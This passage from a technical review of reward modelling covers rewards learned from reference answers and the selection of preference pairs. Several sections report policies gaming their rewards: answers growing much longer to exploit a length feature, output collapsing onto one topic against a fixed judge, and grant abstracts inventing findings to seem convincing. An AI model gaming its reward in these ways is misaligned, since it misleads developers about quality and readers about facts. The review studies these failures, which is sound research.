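Closer imitation does not explain the gain after SFT either. The SFT model's answers were already hard to tell from the references, with an AUC of 0.522. During PARED training, the distance between the policy's answers and the references on the eight features grew from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the policy won more comparisons.

In a test where the classifier was fitted once at the start and never retrained, length had large positive weights for both audiences. The policy, starting from the SFT model, exploited this by writing longer answers. Their average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the references averaged 532. By the end, the AUC had fallen to 0.076, so the classifier almost always scored the policy's answers above the references. When the classifier was retrained regularly, answers grew only from 553 to 648 tokens and the AUC stayed near 0.54. The retrained version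 beat the original model 85.8% of the time and the fixed version 58.1%.

When the researchers removed length from the features, the fixed and retrained versions did about equally well, winning 83.7% and 84.6%. Retraining had therefore helped mainly because the policy could easily exploit the classifier's length feature. The researchers could trace the failure to length because the classifier's weights were readable. Doing so would be much harder in a reward model with billions of weights.

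A model wrote the references and another model judged the results, so it is unclear whether people would see the same gains. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may reflect a style or length that the judge scores higher.

### Removing clues about origin

Sun and van der Schaar tried to prevent the classifier from learning the reference author's habits. If GPT-4 writes the references and a small model writes the other answers, the easiest differences to learn are the verbs and formatting GPT-4 uses most. They therefore left the references out of the classifier's training data. Instead, they used SFT to teach the small model to imitate the references, then trained the classifier to tell the model's answers after SFT from its answers before. Both sets come from nearly the same model, so they differ mainly in what SFT changed. This works only if SFT improved the answers,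 because the classifier gives higher rewards to answers that show more of the changes SFT made.

They tested the method on prompts from the same Anthropic dataset, using best-of-N with GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness. The classifier chose better answers than versions trained directly on the references. GPT-4 also compared the classifier's choices with those of a reward model trained on human preference pairs. The classifier's choices won 42.2% of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 22.7%. They won 31.8% of the helpfulness comparisons and lost 38.3%, and the rest in both sets were ties. The method therefore roughly matched the reward model trained on human preferences, although GPT-4 was judging methods that had learned from its own answers.

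Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used the reference answers as the chosen answers in preference pairs and the current policy's answers as the rejected ones. They trained an ordinary reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, trained the policy against it, generated new answers and repeated the process. This automatic labelling would often have been wrong for the Reddit summaries. They made it safer by training a 1-billion-parameter policy on 10,000 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Judged by GPT-4o, the small policy's summaries beat the large model's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% after training with the learned reward. However, the large model had itself been trained on comparisons people had already made.

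In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraChat, a public set of conversations. They tested the resulting reward model on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Its average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 69.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 37.3% to 79.6%. On safety, its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, no better than guessing. This may be because the model learns only the preferences shown in its reference answers, and it can learn little about when to refuse from a set of helpful conversations.

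### Training the judge alongside the policy

A larger classifier can examine the whole text instead of a few chosen features. But it can also find many more superficial clues, so training has to continue until those clues stop working.

Cai and colleagues' RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then writes an answer. The critic reasons about that answer and the reference answer together, then either picks the one it judges to be the reference or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward for picking correctly, the policy gets one when the critic picks wrongly, and both get a partial reward for a tie.

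The researchers showed the critic both answers because a classifier given one at a time ends up guessing at random as the policy improves, which makes the reward noisy. On a set of mathematics problems, judging single answers reduced the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 41.3% to 36.9%. The policy also learned to cycle through a few tricks, returning to each once the critic could no longer detect it. The researchers therefore drew half of the critic's training pairs from a store of earlier answers. Without that store, accuracy fell to 35.4%.

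*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) describes Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), which uses a separate judge that can be much larger than the policy. The judge is given one final answer, without the reasoning behind it, and estimates the probability that the answer is a reference. That probability is the policy's only reward. To keep the judge from getting too far ahead of the policy, the researchers skip the judge's updates when it classifies too accurately.

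Both groups tested their methods on problems that a program can check, but gave the learned reward no access to the check. The table shows the share of correct answers. The first two rows are for RARO, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the other three are for RAL with its best judge.

| Task | SFT on references | Learned reward | Reward from automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining four numbers to make 24 | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
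| General mathematics | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Writing an arithmetic expression in code | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Working out a chemical formula | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

A reward learned from references can come close to an automatic check or match it. The advantage over imitation was clearest in multiplication. The references gave only the final product, so copying them taught the model almost nothing about how to calculate it. With a learned reward, the policy had to find its own reasoning. On chemical formulas, however, plain SFT did better than either kind of reinforcement learning, so the more complicated method isn't always worth using.

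RAL's results required large judges and long training. On the coding task, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters brought the policy to only 71.8%. Passing the automatic check took a 32-billion-parameter judge and about 4,000 training steps. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer than the methods they compared it with. RARO, too, needed more training steps than a checked reward to reach similar accuracy.

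These methods are most useful where no automatic check exists, but the evidence there is more mixed. With GPT-5 as the judge, poems from RARO's 7-billion-parameter model beat expert poems 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for SFT. RARO's rewards fluctuated during training, and Cai and colleagues could not say whether this was harmful instability or occurred because many styles of poem can be equally good.

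Bou and colleagues trained a model to write scientific abstracts that resembled a set of biemedical ones, without telling it the subject. They trained the judge that rewarded it at the same time. For comparison, they trained a second model against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given the subject and shown a real abstract beside each generated one. The second model's reward kept rising, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. The first model learned to write about biomedicine in general, and its abstracts were about as varied at the end as at the start.

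Their hardest test was writing abstracts for US medical research grants from the title alone. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract and tried to pick out the generated one. People with a biomedical PhD, or studying for one, chose wrongly 55% of the time for RAL, 44% for the same model before training and between 21% and 37% for three leading commercial models. Five AI judges chose wrongly about 35% of the time for RAL and at most 4% for the others.

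This test measures resemblance, and a convincing abstract is not necessarily a good one. The later abstracts contained hypotheses based on preliminary findings, as real applications do, but the policy was given only a title, so it must have made those findings up. A person judging honesty or scientific value would have marked the abstracts down for this, but judging by resemblance alone gave no reason to. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the policy and the judge real research results as the next step.

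### Scoring against a reference

A scorer can compare each answer with the reference answer for the same prompt, instead of learning what references have in common. This requires a reference for every training prompt, but it lets the standard vary by prompt.

The method that needs the fewest resources is to count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. BLEU, an old measure from machine translation, counts how many sequences of one to four words in an answer also occur in the reference, and penalises answers that are too short. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared. With five references from different models, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

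This is a surprisingly good result for such a simple measure, since the similar ROUGE did no better than chance on the improved summaries described earlier. The chatbot answers were probably easier to tell apart, because such answers often differ in plain facts and in whether they follow the requested format. For example, one user asked for the world's population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English. The answer with the right figure, 6.1 billion, and a heading for each language shared more word sequences with the reference. The quality of the reference also mattered. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72% agreement, but one from a model with 0.5 billion parameters gave 60.9%, which is worse than choosing the longer answer.

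Chang and colleagues then trained with BLEU as the reward, using 5,000 prompts with one reference answer each. The figures are averages over four instruction-following tests, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Starting model | Before training | SFT | 8B reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

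BLEU came close to the reward model and could score answers up to 48 times faster. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models without knowing which model wrote which. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, which trains a reward model to score a candidate answer by its similarity to a reference answer to the same prompt. In the first stage of training, the researchers generate answers with many different language models and train the reward model to give a higher score when both answers come from the same model than when they come from different ones. This needs no human labels, but it again teaches the reward model only where answers came from. In the second stage, people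 rank three answers to a prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. POLAR therefore needs fewer human comparisons, but it still needs some.

Training Llama-3.1-8B with the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR as the reward model raised its average score on 20 tests from 47.4 to 56.3. The best conventional reward model in the comparison, about ten times larger, raised it to 49.6. POLAR used references during training, which gave it an advantage, but the references alone do not explain the result. SFT on the same references left another policy, InternLM3-8B, almost unchanged at 56.4, while training with POLAR raised it to 63.2. Dou and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. A reward model trained on the same human rankings, without the first stage or the references, gave a score of 59.7. Adding the references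 raised this to 60.8, and adding the first stage raised it to 63.2.

All these scorers can undervalue a good answer that differs from the reference. If the reference gives a probability as "1/2" and the policy writes "0.5", a word count finds no match, and BLEU scores agreed least with users' judgements on mathematics and reasoning. A judge that understands the text can recognise that these are equal. It has more trouble when someone asks for a gift idea and the policy suggests something better than the book in the reference. Several references help because an answer can match any of them, but they cannot cover every good answer.

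So far, this problem has done less damage than one might expect. On a set of creative tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.7 after training with BLEU and 67.2 after training with the reward model. Most of these policies were small and were trained with references written by people or much stronger models, so almost any move toward the reference was an improvement. The problem should grow as the policy's answers approach the quality of the references and more of the differences between them are harmless or better.

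### What comparisons add

When annotators compare two answers from the same policy, the policy's habits can't explain which one they choose, so the reward model has to learn from whatever the annotators liked. Annotators may prefer things that have little to do with quality, such as length, but their labels are still judgements about the answers. In the example with long and short answers, they could have preferred the short, correct one.

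Comparisons also remain useful once the policy's answers are as good as the references. An ideal classifier then gives every answer 0.5, so the reward no longer distinguishes between them. Annotators can still tell which of two answers is better, even if both are better than the reference. This is how the summaries described earlier could surpass the ones people had written.

The direct tests do not show that preference comparisons have a large advantage over good answers alone while the policy is still worse than its reference answers. Sun and van der Schaar found that their classifier did better than human preference pairs on harmlessness and somewhat worse on helpfulness. Using BLEU as the reward came within a few points of using a preference-trained reward model for all three starting models. Neither test started with a policy as good as its reference answers, where comparisons should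 help most.

Many of the methods also depend on outside judgements of quality. Zeng and colleagues took their summaries from a model trained on human comparisons, PARED uses another model's grades, and POLAR needs human rankings for its second stage. RAL's work on grant abstracts comes closer to a test of references alone, since people wrote the references and nobody ranked any answers for the task. Even there, the researchers needed people to compare real and generated abstracts to find out how well the training had worked. A developer who relies on references needs similar checks, because neither a classifier nor a similarity score can show whether the references are still better than the policy's own answers.

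## Generating, filtering and clustering candidate answers

Before annotators can compare answers, engineers have to generate candidates and choose which pairs to label. They have to be selective because a person must judge each pair, while generating answers takes little labour. Eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts make 28,000 possible pairs, and most of the methods described here label only one pair per prompt.

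### Sampling from one model or many

The simplest way to get candidates is to give the policy the same prompt several times. A language model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so repeated answers differ. Engineers use a setting called temperature to control how much they differ. It divides the model's raw score for each word before the scores become probabilities. Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. The answers are nearly identical at very low temperatures and turn into nonsense at very high ones.

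Nucleus sampling, a second setting, rules out the least likely words. At 0.9, the model chooses only among the most likely words that together account for 90% of the probability. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, found that changing this setting made little difference. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by DPO on random pairs of its own answers, generated at settings of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. A separate reward model gave the trained models' answers higher scores than the original model's answers 57.9%, 57.1% and 57.5% of the time.

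Answers from one policy tend to share the same gaps. If none of them mentions a drug's main side effect, no pair of them can teach the reward model to value that information. Engineers therefore often collect answers from other models too. For *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues collected answers to every prompt from 30 openly available models in 12 families. They told each model to emphasise helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, chosen at random. In *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (2024), Hu, Li and colleagues say the better answer in a pair should come from a model at least as good as the policy. For a policy with 13 billion parameters, they suggest a model with 65 or 175 billion, or GPT-4.

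On-policy answers have the advantage of resembling the text that the reward model will score during training. Jinnai and Honda cite several studies in which a model learned more from its own answers than from another model's. When they used Mistral's answers to train a different model, Dolly, the gains were small. The trained Dolly's answers scored above the original's 52.0% of the time with random pairs and 54.0% with pairs chosen by the method described below. However, on-policy answers go out of date as the policy changes, while a stored collection can serve many projects.

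### Bad answers from the stronger model

When candidate answers come from different models and the stronger model's answers are usually preferred, the reward model can take a shortcut and learn to recognise that model's style, as the classifiers in the previous section did.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on a family of Nvidia models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual arrangement for part of their data, taking the bad answer from the stronger model and the good answer from the weaker one. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the prompt so that it was slightly off topic. A stronger, later version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, produced the bad answer by responding to the altered prompt, and the original DeepSeek-V3 supplied the good answer.

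Suppose a user asks how to prune an apple tree in winter, and the altered prompt asks how to plant one. The stronger model's answer may be fluent and well organised, but it doesn't answer the user's question. A reward model that ranks answers by fluency will get this pair wrong, so it has to learn to check the answer against the prompt. Wang, Lee and colleagues used deliberately bad answers from the stronger model because the pairs would otherwise be too easy to tell apart. They also tried telling strong models to make subtle mistakes, but this did not work.

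Nobody had to compare the two answers in these pairs, because how the researchers made each pair determined its label. They did check the quality of the altered prompts by hand and with an AI judge. The full training set had 82,000 pairs, of which about 46,000 came from Nvidia's human-labelled HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 collections. For the latter, the researchers dropped pairs that annotators had rated about equal.

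It is unclear how much the generated pairs help on their own, because the published comparisons of reward models vary the underlying network and not the data. In those comparisons, smaller reward models' scores depended more on style than on overall quality, so these models would probably benefit most from pairs in which the better-written answer is wrong.

### From 1,000 prompts to 180 usable pairs

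Hu and colleagues, who worked at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and two universities, published an unusually clear account of how many candidates survive filtering. Their process has four steps:

1. The SFT model and GPT-4 each answer every prompt. An existing reward model scores both answers, standing in for the one still to be trained. The researchers keep a prompt only if GPT-4's answer scores higher by more than a set threshold, since the policy has little to learn from prompts that it already answers about as well as GPT-4. This removes about 10% of prompts.
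2. Several models of different sizes and settings answer the remaining prompts, and the researchers form pairs from their answers.
3. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 5, using different criteria for different kinds of prompt. The researchers discard pairs with equal grades, which they expect to teach the reward model nothing. They also discard pairs with extreme differences, such as 5 and 1, because they expect the reward model to tell these apart already. About 60% of pairs go at this step.
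4. Annotators review the remaining pairs, and the researchers discard nearly half of these as unsuitable for training.

With one pair per prompt, 900 of 1,000 prompts would remain after the first step. Annotators would review 360 pairs, and about 180 would reach the reward model (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18). The automatic steps save annotators from reading 640 pairs, but half of the pairs they do read produce no training data.

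In the experiment, about 150,000 filtered prompts led to 54,000 pairs before human review and 30,000 after it. Hu and colleagues trained reward models on each set and measured how often the models scored the preferred answer higher in four public datasets.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Anthropic helpfulness | OpenAI summaries | Stanford Reddit comments | WebGPT answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
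| 13 billion parameters | 54,000 before review | 68.7% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 65.9% | 67.5% |
| 13 billion parameters | 30,000 after review | 69.6% | 68.6% | 68.1% | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| 65 billion parameters | 54,000 before review | 69.9% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 71.4% | 70.4% |
| 65 billion parameters | 30,000 after review | 71.4% | 71.4% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 71.4% |

Reward models trained on the reviewed data were slightly better despite using 44% fewer pairs, except that the larger model did worse on WebGPT. They also did better at choosing the best of up to 50 answers to prompts from AlignBench, a Chinese-language test. These results support the human review but provide little evidence about the automatic filters, because both sets had already been filtered and the researchers did not train a reward model on unfiltered pairs.

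The rule about equal grades is also crude, because GPT-4 may give a 4 to two answers that a person could easily rank, and the annotators will never see that pair. The process is slow. Hu and colleagues recommend it for the later stages of improving a reward model or for particular subjects, and suggest starting with public data or labels from AI models.

### Matching lengths and removing near-copies

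If the chosen answer is usually the longer one, a reward model can learn to reward length, as PARED's classifier did. Engineers can prevent this by pairing answers of similar length.

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, give an exact rule for their test of reward models on questions about videos. They pair two answers only if

(difference in word count) ÷ (word count of the shorter answer) < 0.25

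A pair of answers with 400 and 480 words has a ratio of 0.2 and passes, but a pair with 400 and 520 words has a ratio of 0.3 and fails. In the finished test, chosen answers averaged 1,143 words and rejected answers 1,159, so a reward model would gain little by always picking the longer answer.

Training a reward model only on pairs matched for length excludes cases where the longer answer is better because it covers more, or the shorter one is better because it omits padding. The model then has no examples from which to learn when extra length is worthwhile.

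Wei and colleagues also dropped every question that all the models answered correctly or all answered incorrectly, because each pair needed one correct and one incorrect answer. Three people then checked whether the reasoning in each answer supported its conclusion. One objection was enough to remove a pair from the test, which cut the number of pairs from 2,450 to 2,100.

Near-copies are a more common waste. Several models may give the same answer to a factual question, and Hu and colleagues point out that comparing those answers wastes an annotator's time. Exact copies are easy to find. To find paraphrases, engineers compare the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers, usually by cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.8. Engineers can then drop any answer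 whose similarity to one already kept is above a threshold.

A similarity threshold is risky where small differences matter. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" may have very similar embeddings, but one of them could be dangerous. A strict filter against near-copies would remove one of the two, so medical, legal and mathematical answers need a looser threshold or a separate check of names and numbers.

### Grouping the answers

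After removing near-copies, a project may still have many answers that make the same point. Clustering groups answers with similar embeddings. A common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The answer closest to each centre then represents its group.

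Suppose a policy gives eight answers to someone who asks how to sleep before an early flight. Five recommend going to bed earlier over several days, two recommend a sleeping pill, and one recommends a later flight. Eight answers make 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 possible pairs, 10 of which compare two versions of the bedtime advice. Keeping one answer from each of the three groups leaves 3 pairs, each comparing two different kinds of advice.

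Clustering does not show which group of answers is best, and neither does a group's size. The only answer that suggests a later flight might be the most useful or the silliest. The groups also depend on what the embedding measures. If length or tone strongly affects the embedding, clustering may separate chatty answers from formal ones and put good and bad advice together. Choosing one answer to represent each group can also leave out a better one, such as a version of the bedtime advice that gives a workable schedule.

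### Choosing two answers to stand for the rest

Jinnai and Honda's method, Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization (AEPO), selects answers without forming groups. It looks for a small subset whose members resemble the other candidates but not each other. From N answers, it selects the subset Y of k answers that maximises

sum over each y in Y of [(1/N) × total similarity of y to the other N − 1 answers] + λ × diversity of Y

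Diversity is the sum of the similarities between members of Y, counting each pair in both directions, divided by k and negated. For k = 2, this is the negative of the similarity between the two answers. The setting λ controls the weight given to diversity.

In the sleep example, suppose similarity is 0.9 within a group and 0.3 between groups. An answer with the bedtime advice scores (4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3)/8 = 0.56 for representativeness, one with the pill advice scores 0.34, and the later flight scores 0.26. With λ = 0, AEPO selects two versions of the bedtime advice, whose scores total 1.13. With λ = 1, subtracting their similarity lowers that total to 1.13 − 0.9 = 0.23, so AEPO instead selects a bedtime answer and a pill answer, which together score 0.56 + 0.34 − 0.3 = 0.60.

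Jinnai and Honda tested AEPO with up to 128 answers per prompt and k = 2. They used an existing reward model in place of annotators and trained the policy by DPO. They compared AEPO with random pairs and with West-of-N, which scores all N answers and pairs the best with the worst. West-of-N needs more labels per prompt, so they gave it fewer prompts to keep the total number of labels equal. The table shows how often a different reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the SFT model's.

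| Method | Total labels | AlpacaFarm (general requests) | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | same | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| AEPO, λ = 1 | same | 60.3% | 62.1% | 71.6% |
| Best and worst of 4, half the prompts | same | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Best and worst of 8, a quarter of the prompts | same | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| Best and worst of 128, all prompts | 64 times as many | 67.3% | 64.9% | 72.4% |

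Without extra labels, AEPO gained about 3 points over random pairs on two of the datasets. On helpfulness it made almost no difference, and a second reward model scored it slightly below random pairs. On general requests, labelling everything was much better than any selection method, so choosing pairs well made up for only part of the missing labels.

With λ = 0, AEPO selects near-copies and, as expected, did worse than random pairs on AlpacaFarm, at 55.3%. Jinnai and Honda called the similarity term a measure of quality in the 2024 paper, but in the published version, *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2025), they call it representativeness. The newer name is more accurate, because if most of a policy's answers contain the same mistake, the most representative answer will contain it too.

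### How different the two answers should be

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*REAL*, 2024) tested whether annotators' time is better spent comparing similar or dissimilar answers. They computed each answer's embedding by averaging the language model's last-layer activations over the answer, excluding the prompt. These embeddings hardly changed during DPO training, so engineers can select all the pairs once, before labelling begins.

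Zhang and colleagues sorted Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs by cosine similarity and trained three small models by DPO on the more similar half, the less similar half or a random half. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to 100 prompts with those of the SFT models. Training on the less similar half did better than training on the more similar half in all six comparisons, by 2 to 6 percentage points. Each win rate has a standard error of more than 4 points, so any single gap is weak evidence, but the consistent direction is meaningful. They estimate that choosing dissimilar pairs saved between 28% and 65% of the labelling.

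Their explanation is that dissimilar pairs have cleaner labels. When GPT-4 relabelled 200 pairs of each kind, it agreed with the original labels more often on the dissimilar ones.

They also tried clustering on Reddit questions with three answers each. They split the answers into two groups with k-means and paired the answers nearest the two centres. Models trained on these pairs had a wider average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers than models trained on any other selection. But with three answers, one group has two members equally far from its centre, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The selected pairs are therefore a mixture of the most dissimilar pairs and random ones, and we can learn little from them about clustering larger sets.

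Two answers can be very different but equally good, as two poems can. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) proposes a measure, the Distance Calibrated Reward Margin, that rises with the gap between the two answers' reward-model scores and falls with the distance between their texts. Suppose two pairs have the same gap in score, but the answers in the first differ only in a corrected date, while those in the second also differ in tone, length and layout. The first pair gets the higher DCRM, because a model trained on it has little to learn from except the date.

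Huang and Goyal generate N answers from one model, or N from each of two models, and select the pair with the highest DCRM from the N × N combinations. The paired answers were closer to each other than those in the original training sets, while the gap in their scores stayed reasonably large. Policies trained on the selected pairs improved on three tests of open-ended requests.

*REAL*, by contrast, favours answers that are far apart. Zhang and colleagues had no scores, so they used distance as a rough sign that one answer might be clearly better. Once a reward model has estimated how much better one answer is, further distance is mostly a distraction. However, DCRM needs a fairly good reward model before the annotators begin, and a new project may not have one.

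Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, looked at how large the gap in score should be. They generated 200 answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ. They took seven answers: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven answers make 21 pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each of four policies by DPO. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the chosen answer scored about μ + 2σ. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge, and are corrected for length.

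| Score of the rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 42.6% |
| μ − 2σ | 48.2% |
| μ − σ | 47.7% |
| μ | 47.8% |
| μ + σ | 34.6% |

For this policy, rejected answers with scores anywhere from μ − 2σ to μ worked about equally well. Results were much worse when the rejected answer was nearly as good as the chosen one, and clearly worse when it was the worst of 200. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest gave the lowest training loss of the six pairings tracked but a weaker policy, which Xiao and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may also be bad in an unusual way, such as breaking off after one line, and learning to avoid that teaches a policy little about ordinary mistakes.

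They recommend using the best of all the generated answers as the chosen answer and the worst of five random ones as the rejected answer. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of five lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, well inside the range that worked. With 400 answers per prompt, this rule reached a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best of the 400 with the worst.

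### Pairs for a reward model

AEPO, *REAL*, *DCRM* and *Finding the Sweet Spot* measured success by training a policy directly on the pairs, mostly with DPO. None tested whether the same pairs produce a better separate reward model. Melikidze and colleagues tested both uses and found that the results differed sharply between them.

In one study, researchers had an AI judge label pairs of answers for about 60,000 prompts and compared nine ways of selecting those pairs. Two new methods use a group of small networks that each estimate an answer's score. The average of these scores is the estimate, and their spread measures its uncertainty. One method, DeltaUCB, selects the pair with the largest plausible gap in score. Suppose answer A has an estimated score of 1.0 ± 0.2, B has 0.8 ± 0.9 and C has −0.5 ± 0.3. A could beat C by at most 1.2 − (−0.8) = 2.0, and B could beat C by up to 1.7 − (−0.8)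 = 2.5. DeltaUCB therefore selects B and C, even though A has a higher estimate than B. The other method, DRTS, draws a random score for each answer from within its uncertainty and pairs an answer that drew a high score with one that drew a low score.

The table shows gains in percentage points over the starting model. The DPO column averages four tests of the policy, and the last column shows results on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

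| How the pair was selected | Answers judged per prompt | Gain with DPO | Gain for a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model over small Qwen model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

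One way to build preference pairs without a judge is to always prefer the answer of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to that of one with 0.6 billion. This method gave the best DPO result but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, since every pair comes from the same two models. A reward model can learn to tell those two apart without learning to rank answers from other models.

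Random pairs, by contrast, did poorly with DPO but quite well for reward models. DPO trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by the two new methods beat DPO trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full original dataset. A developer who wants a separate reward model should therefore expect to save far fewer labels than the DPO results suggest. The methods also require more computing, because all 30 models answer every prompt.

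Wide gaps still helped in these tests, as long as the pairs were varied. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the same with Anthropic's human-labelled pairs in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a reward model on all the data, used it to measure the score gap in every pair, and trained a second one on the pairs with the widest gaps. They then used each reward model to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The table gives the best result for each way of selecting the data, as judged by GPT-4, which compared the policy's answers with the dataset's preferred ones.

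| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Widest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

The reward models trained on filtered data were about as accurate as the others on test pairs, but they gave higher probabilities to the preferred answers, so the policies may have benefited from a clearer signal. Results generally declined when filtering left less than roughly half of the data. Lin and colleagues think the reward models learned too simple a preference from the remaining pairs.

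People had already labelled all of these pairs, so the filter saved no labour in this experiment. But it uses only the size of the gap, not the label, so a developer could apply it before paying annotators.

### Clean labels or close comparisons

Close pairs have less reliable labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 512 of Anthropic's pairs 12 times each. GPT-4's choices matched the original labels less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the narrowest gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the widest. More labels per pair would help, but Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating the true split of opinion on a close pair to within 10 percentage points takes between 28 and 97 labels, depending on the split and the confidence required.

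A close pair can still be valuable, because the reward model has more to learn where it is uncertain. The training rule from the first section shows how the two considerations combine. Let p be the probability that the reward model already gives to the better answer, and a the chance that the annotator labels the pair correctly. A correct label pushes the scores the right way by 1 − p, and a wrong one pushes them the wrong way by p. The average push is

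a(1 − p) − (1 − a)p = a − p

On average, a pair pushes the reward model towards the right ranking only to the extent that the annotator's probability of choosing the better answer, a, exceeds the probability the model already gives that answer, p. The push is 0.1 for a close pair with a = 0.6 and p = 0.5, 0.25 for a clearer pair with a = 0.95 and p = 0.7, and only 0.01 for an obvious pair with a = 0.99 and p = 0.98. This fits Hu and colleagues' decision to discard both equal and extreme pairs. It also explains why pairs with a wide gap in quality can help, since a pair that is easy for the annotator may not yet be easy for the reward model.

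Once the reward model has improved enough to rank the clearer pairs confidently, it can learn only from the close ones. Labelling those well takes more skilled annotators or several labels per pair. Some projects, such as Skywork-Reward-V2, search specifically for pairs similar to those the current reward model gets wrong.

A reward model also has to make close comparisons, because the answers it scores during policy training and in best-of-N come from a single policy and are often similar. Training it on pairs with wide gaps in quality may not prepare it for this, and PARED's classifier struggled with close choices. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a suitable test, in which reward models trained on selected pairs pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. However, two other reward models judge the picks, so the test does not show whether people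 would agree with them.

For a first reward model, the evidence favours varied pairs with a moderate to wide gap in quality. For later versions, developers have good reason to add close pairs from the current policy and pay for more careful labels. Researchers have not yet shown which mixture of pairs works best with human annotators, because most of these experiments used AI judges or existing reward models to label the pairs.

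### When the filter has preferences of its own

Most of these filters rely on a model's judgement of quality, so that model's biases affect which pairs people see. Hu and colleagues use a stand-in reward model to select prompts. If it overrates long answers, it will keep prompts on which GPT-4 wrote more than the SFT model and drop some on which GPT-4's answer was shorter and better. GPT-4 then grades the candidates, and it may undervalue a dry joke or a dialect that many users would enjoy. People choose the final labels, but only for pairs that pass both filters.

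The risk is greater when a reward model selects the training data for its own successor. Lin and colleagues' filter keeps the pairs about which the first reward model is most confident. If that model has learned to reward flattery, it will score a flattering answer far above a blunt one, and the filter will keep the pair. Annotators who dislike flattery can correct this with their labels. When the same model also supplies the labels, as in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, no annotator is there to correct it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the reward model can lead to biased results.

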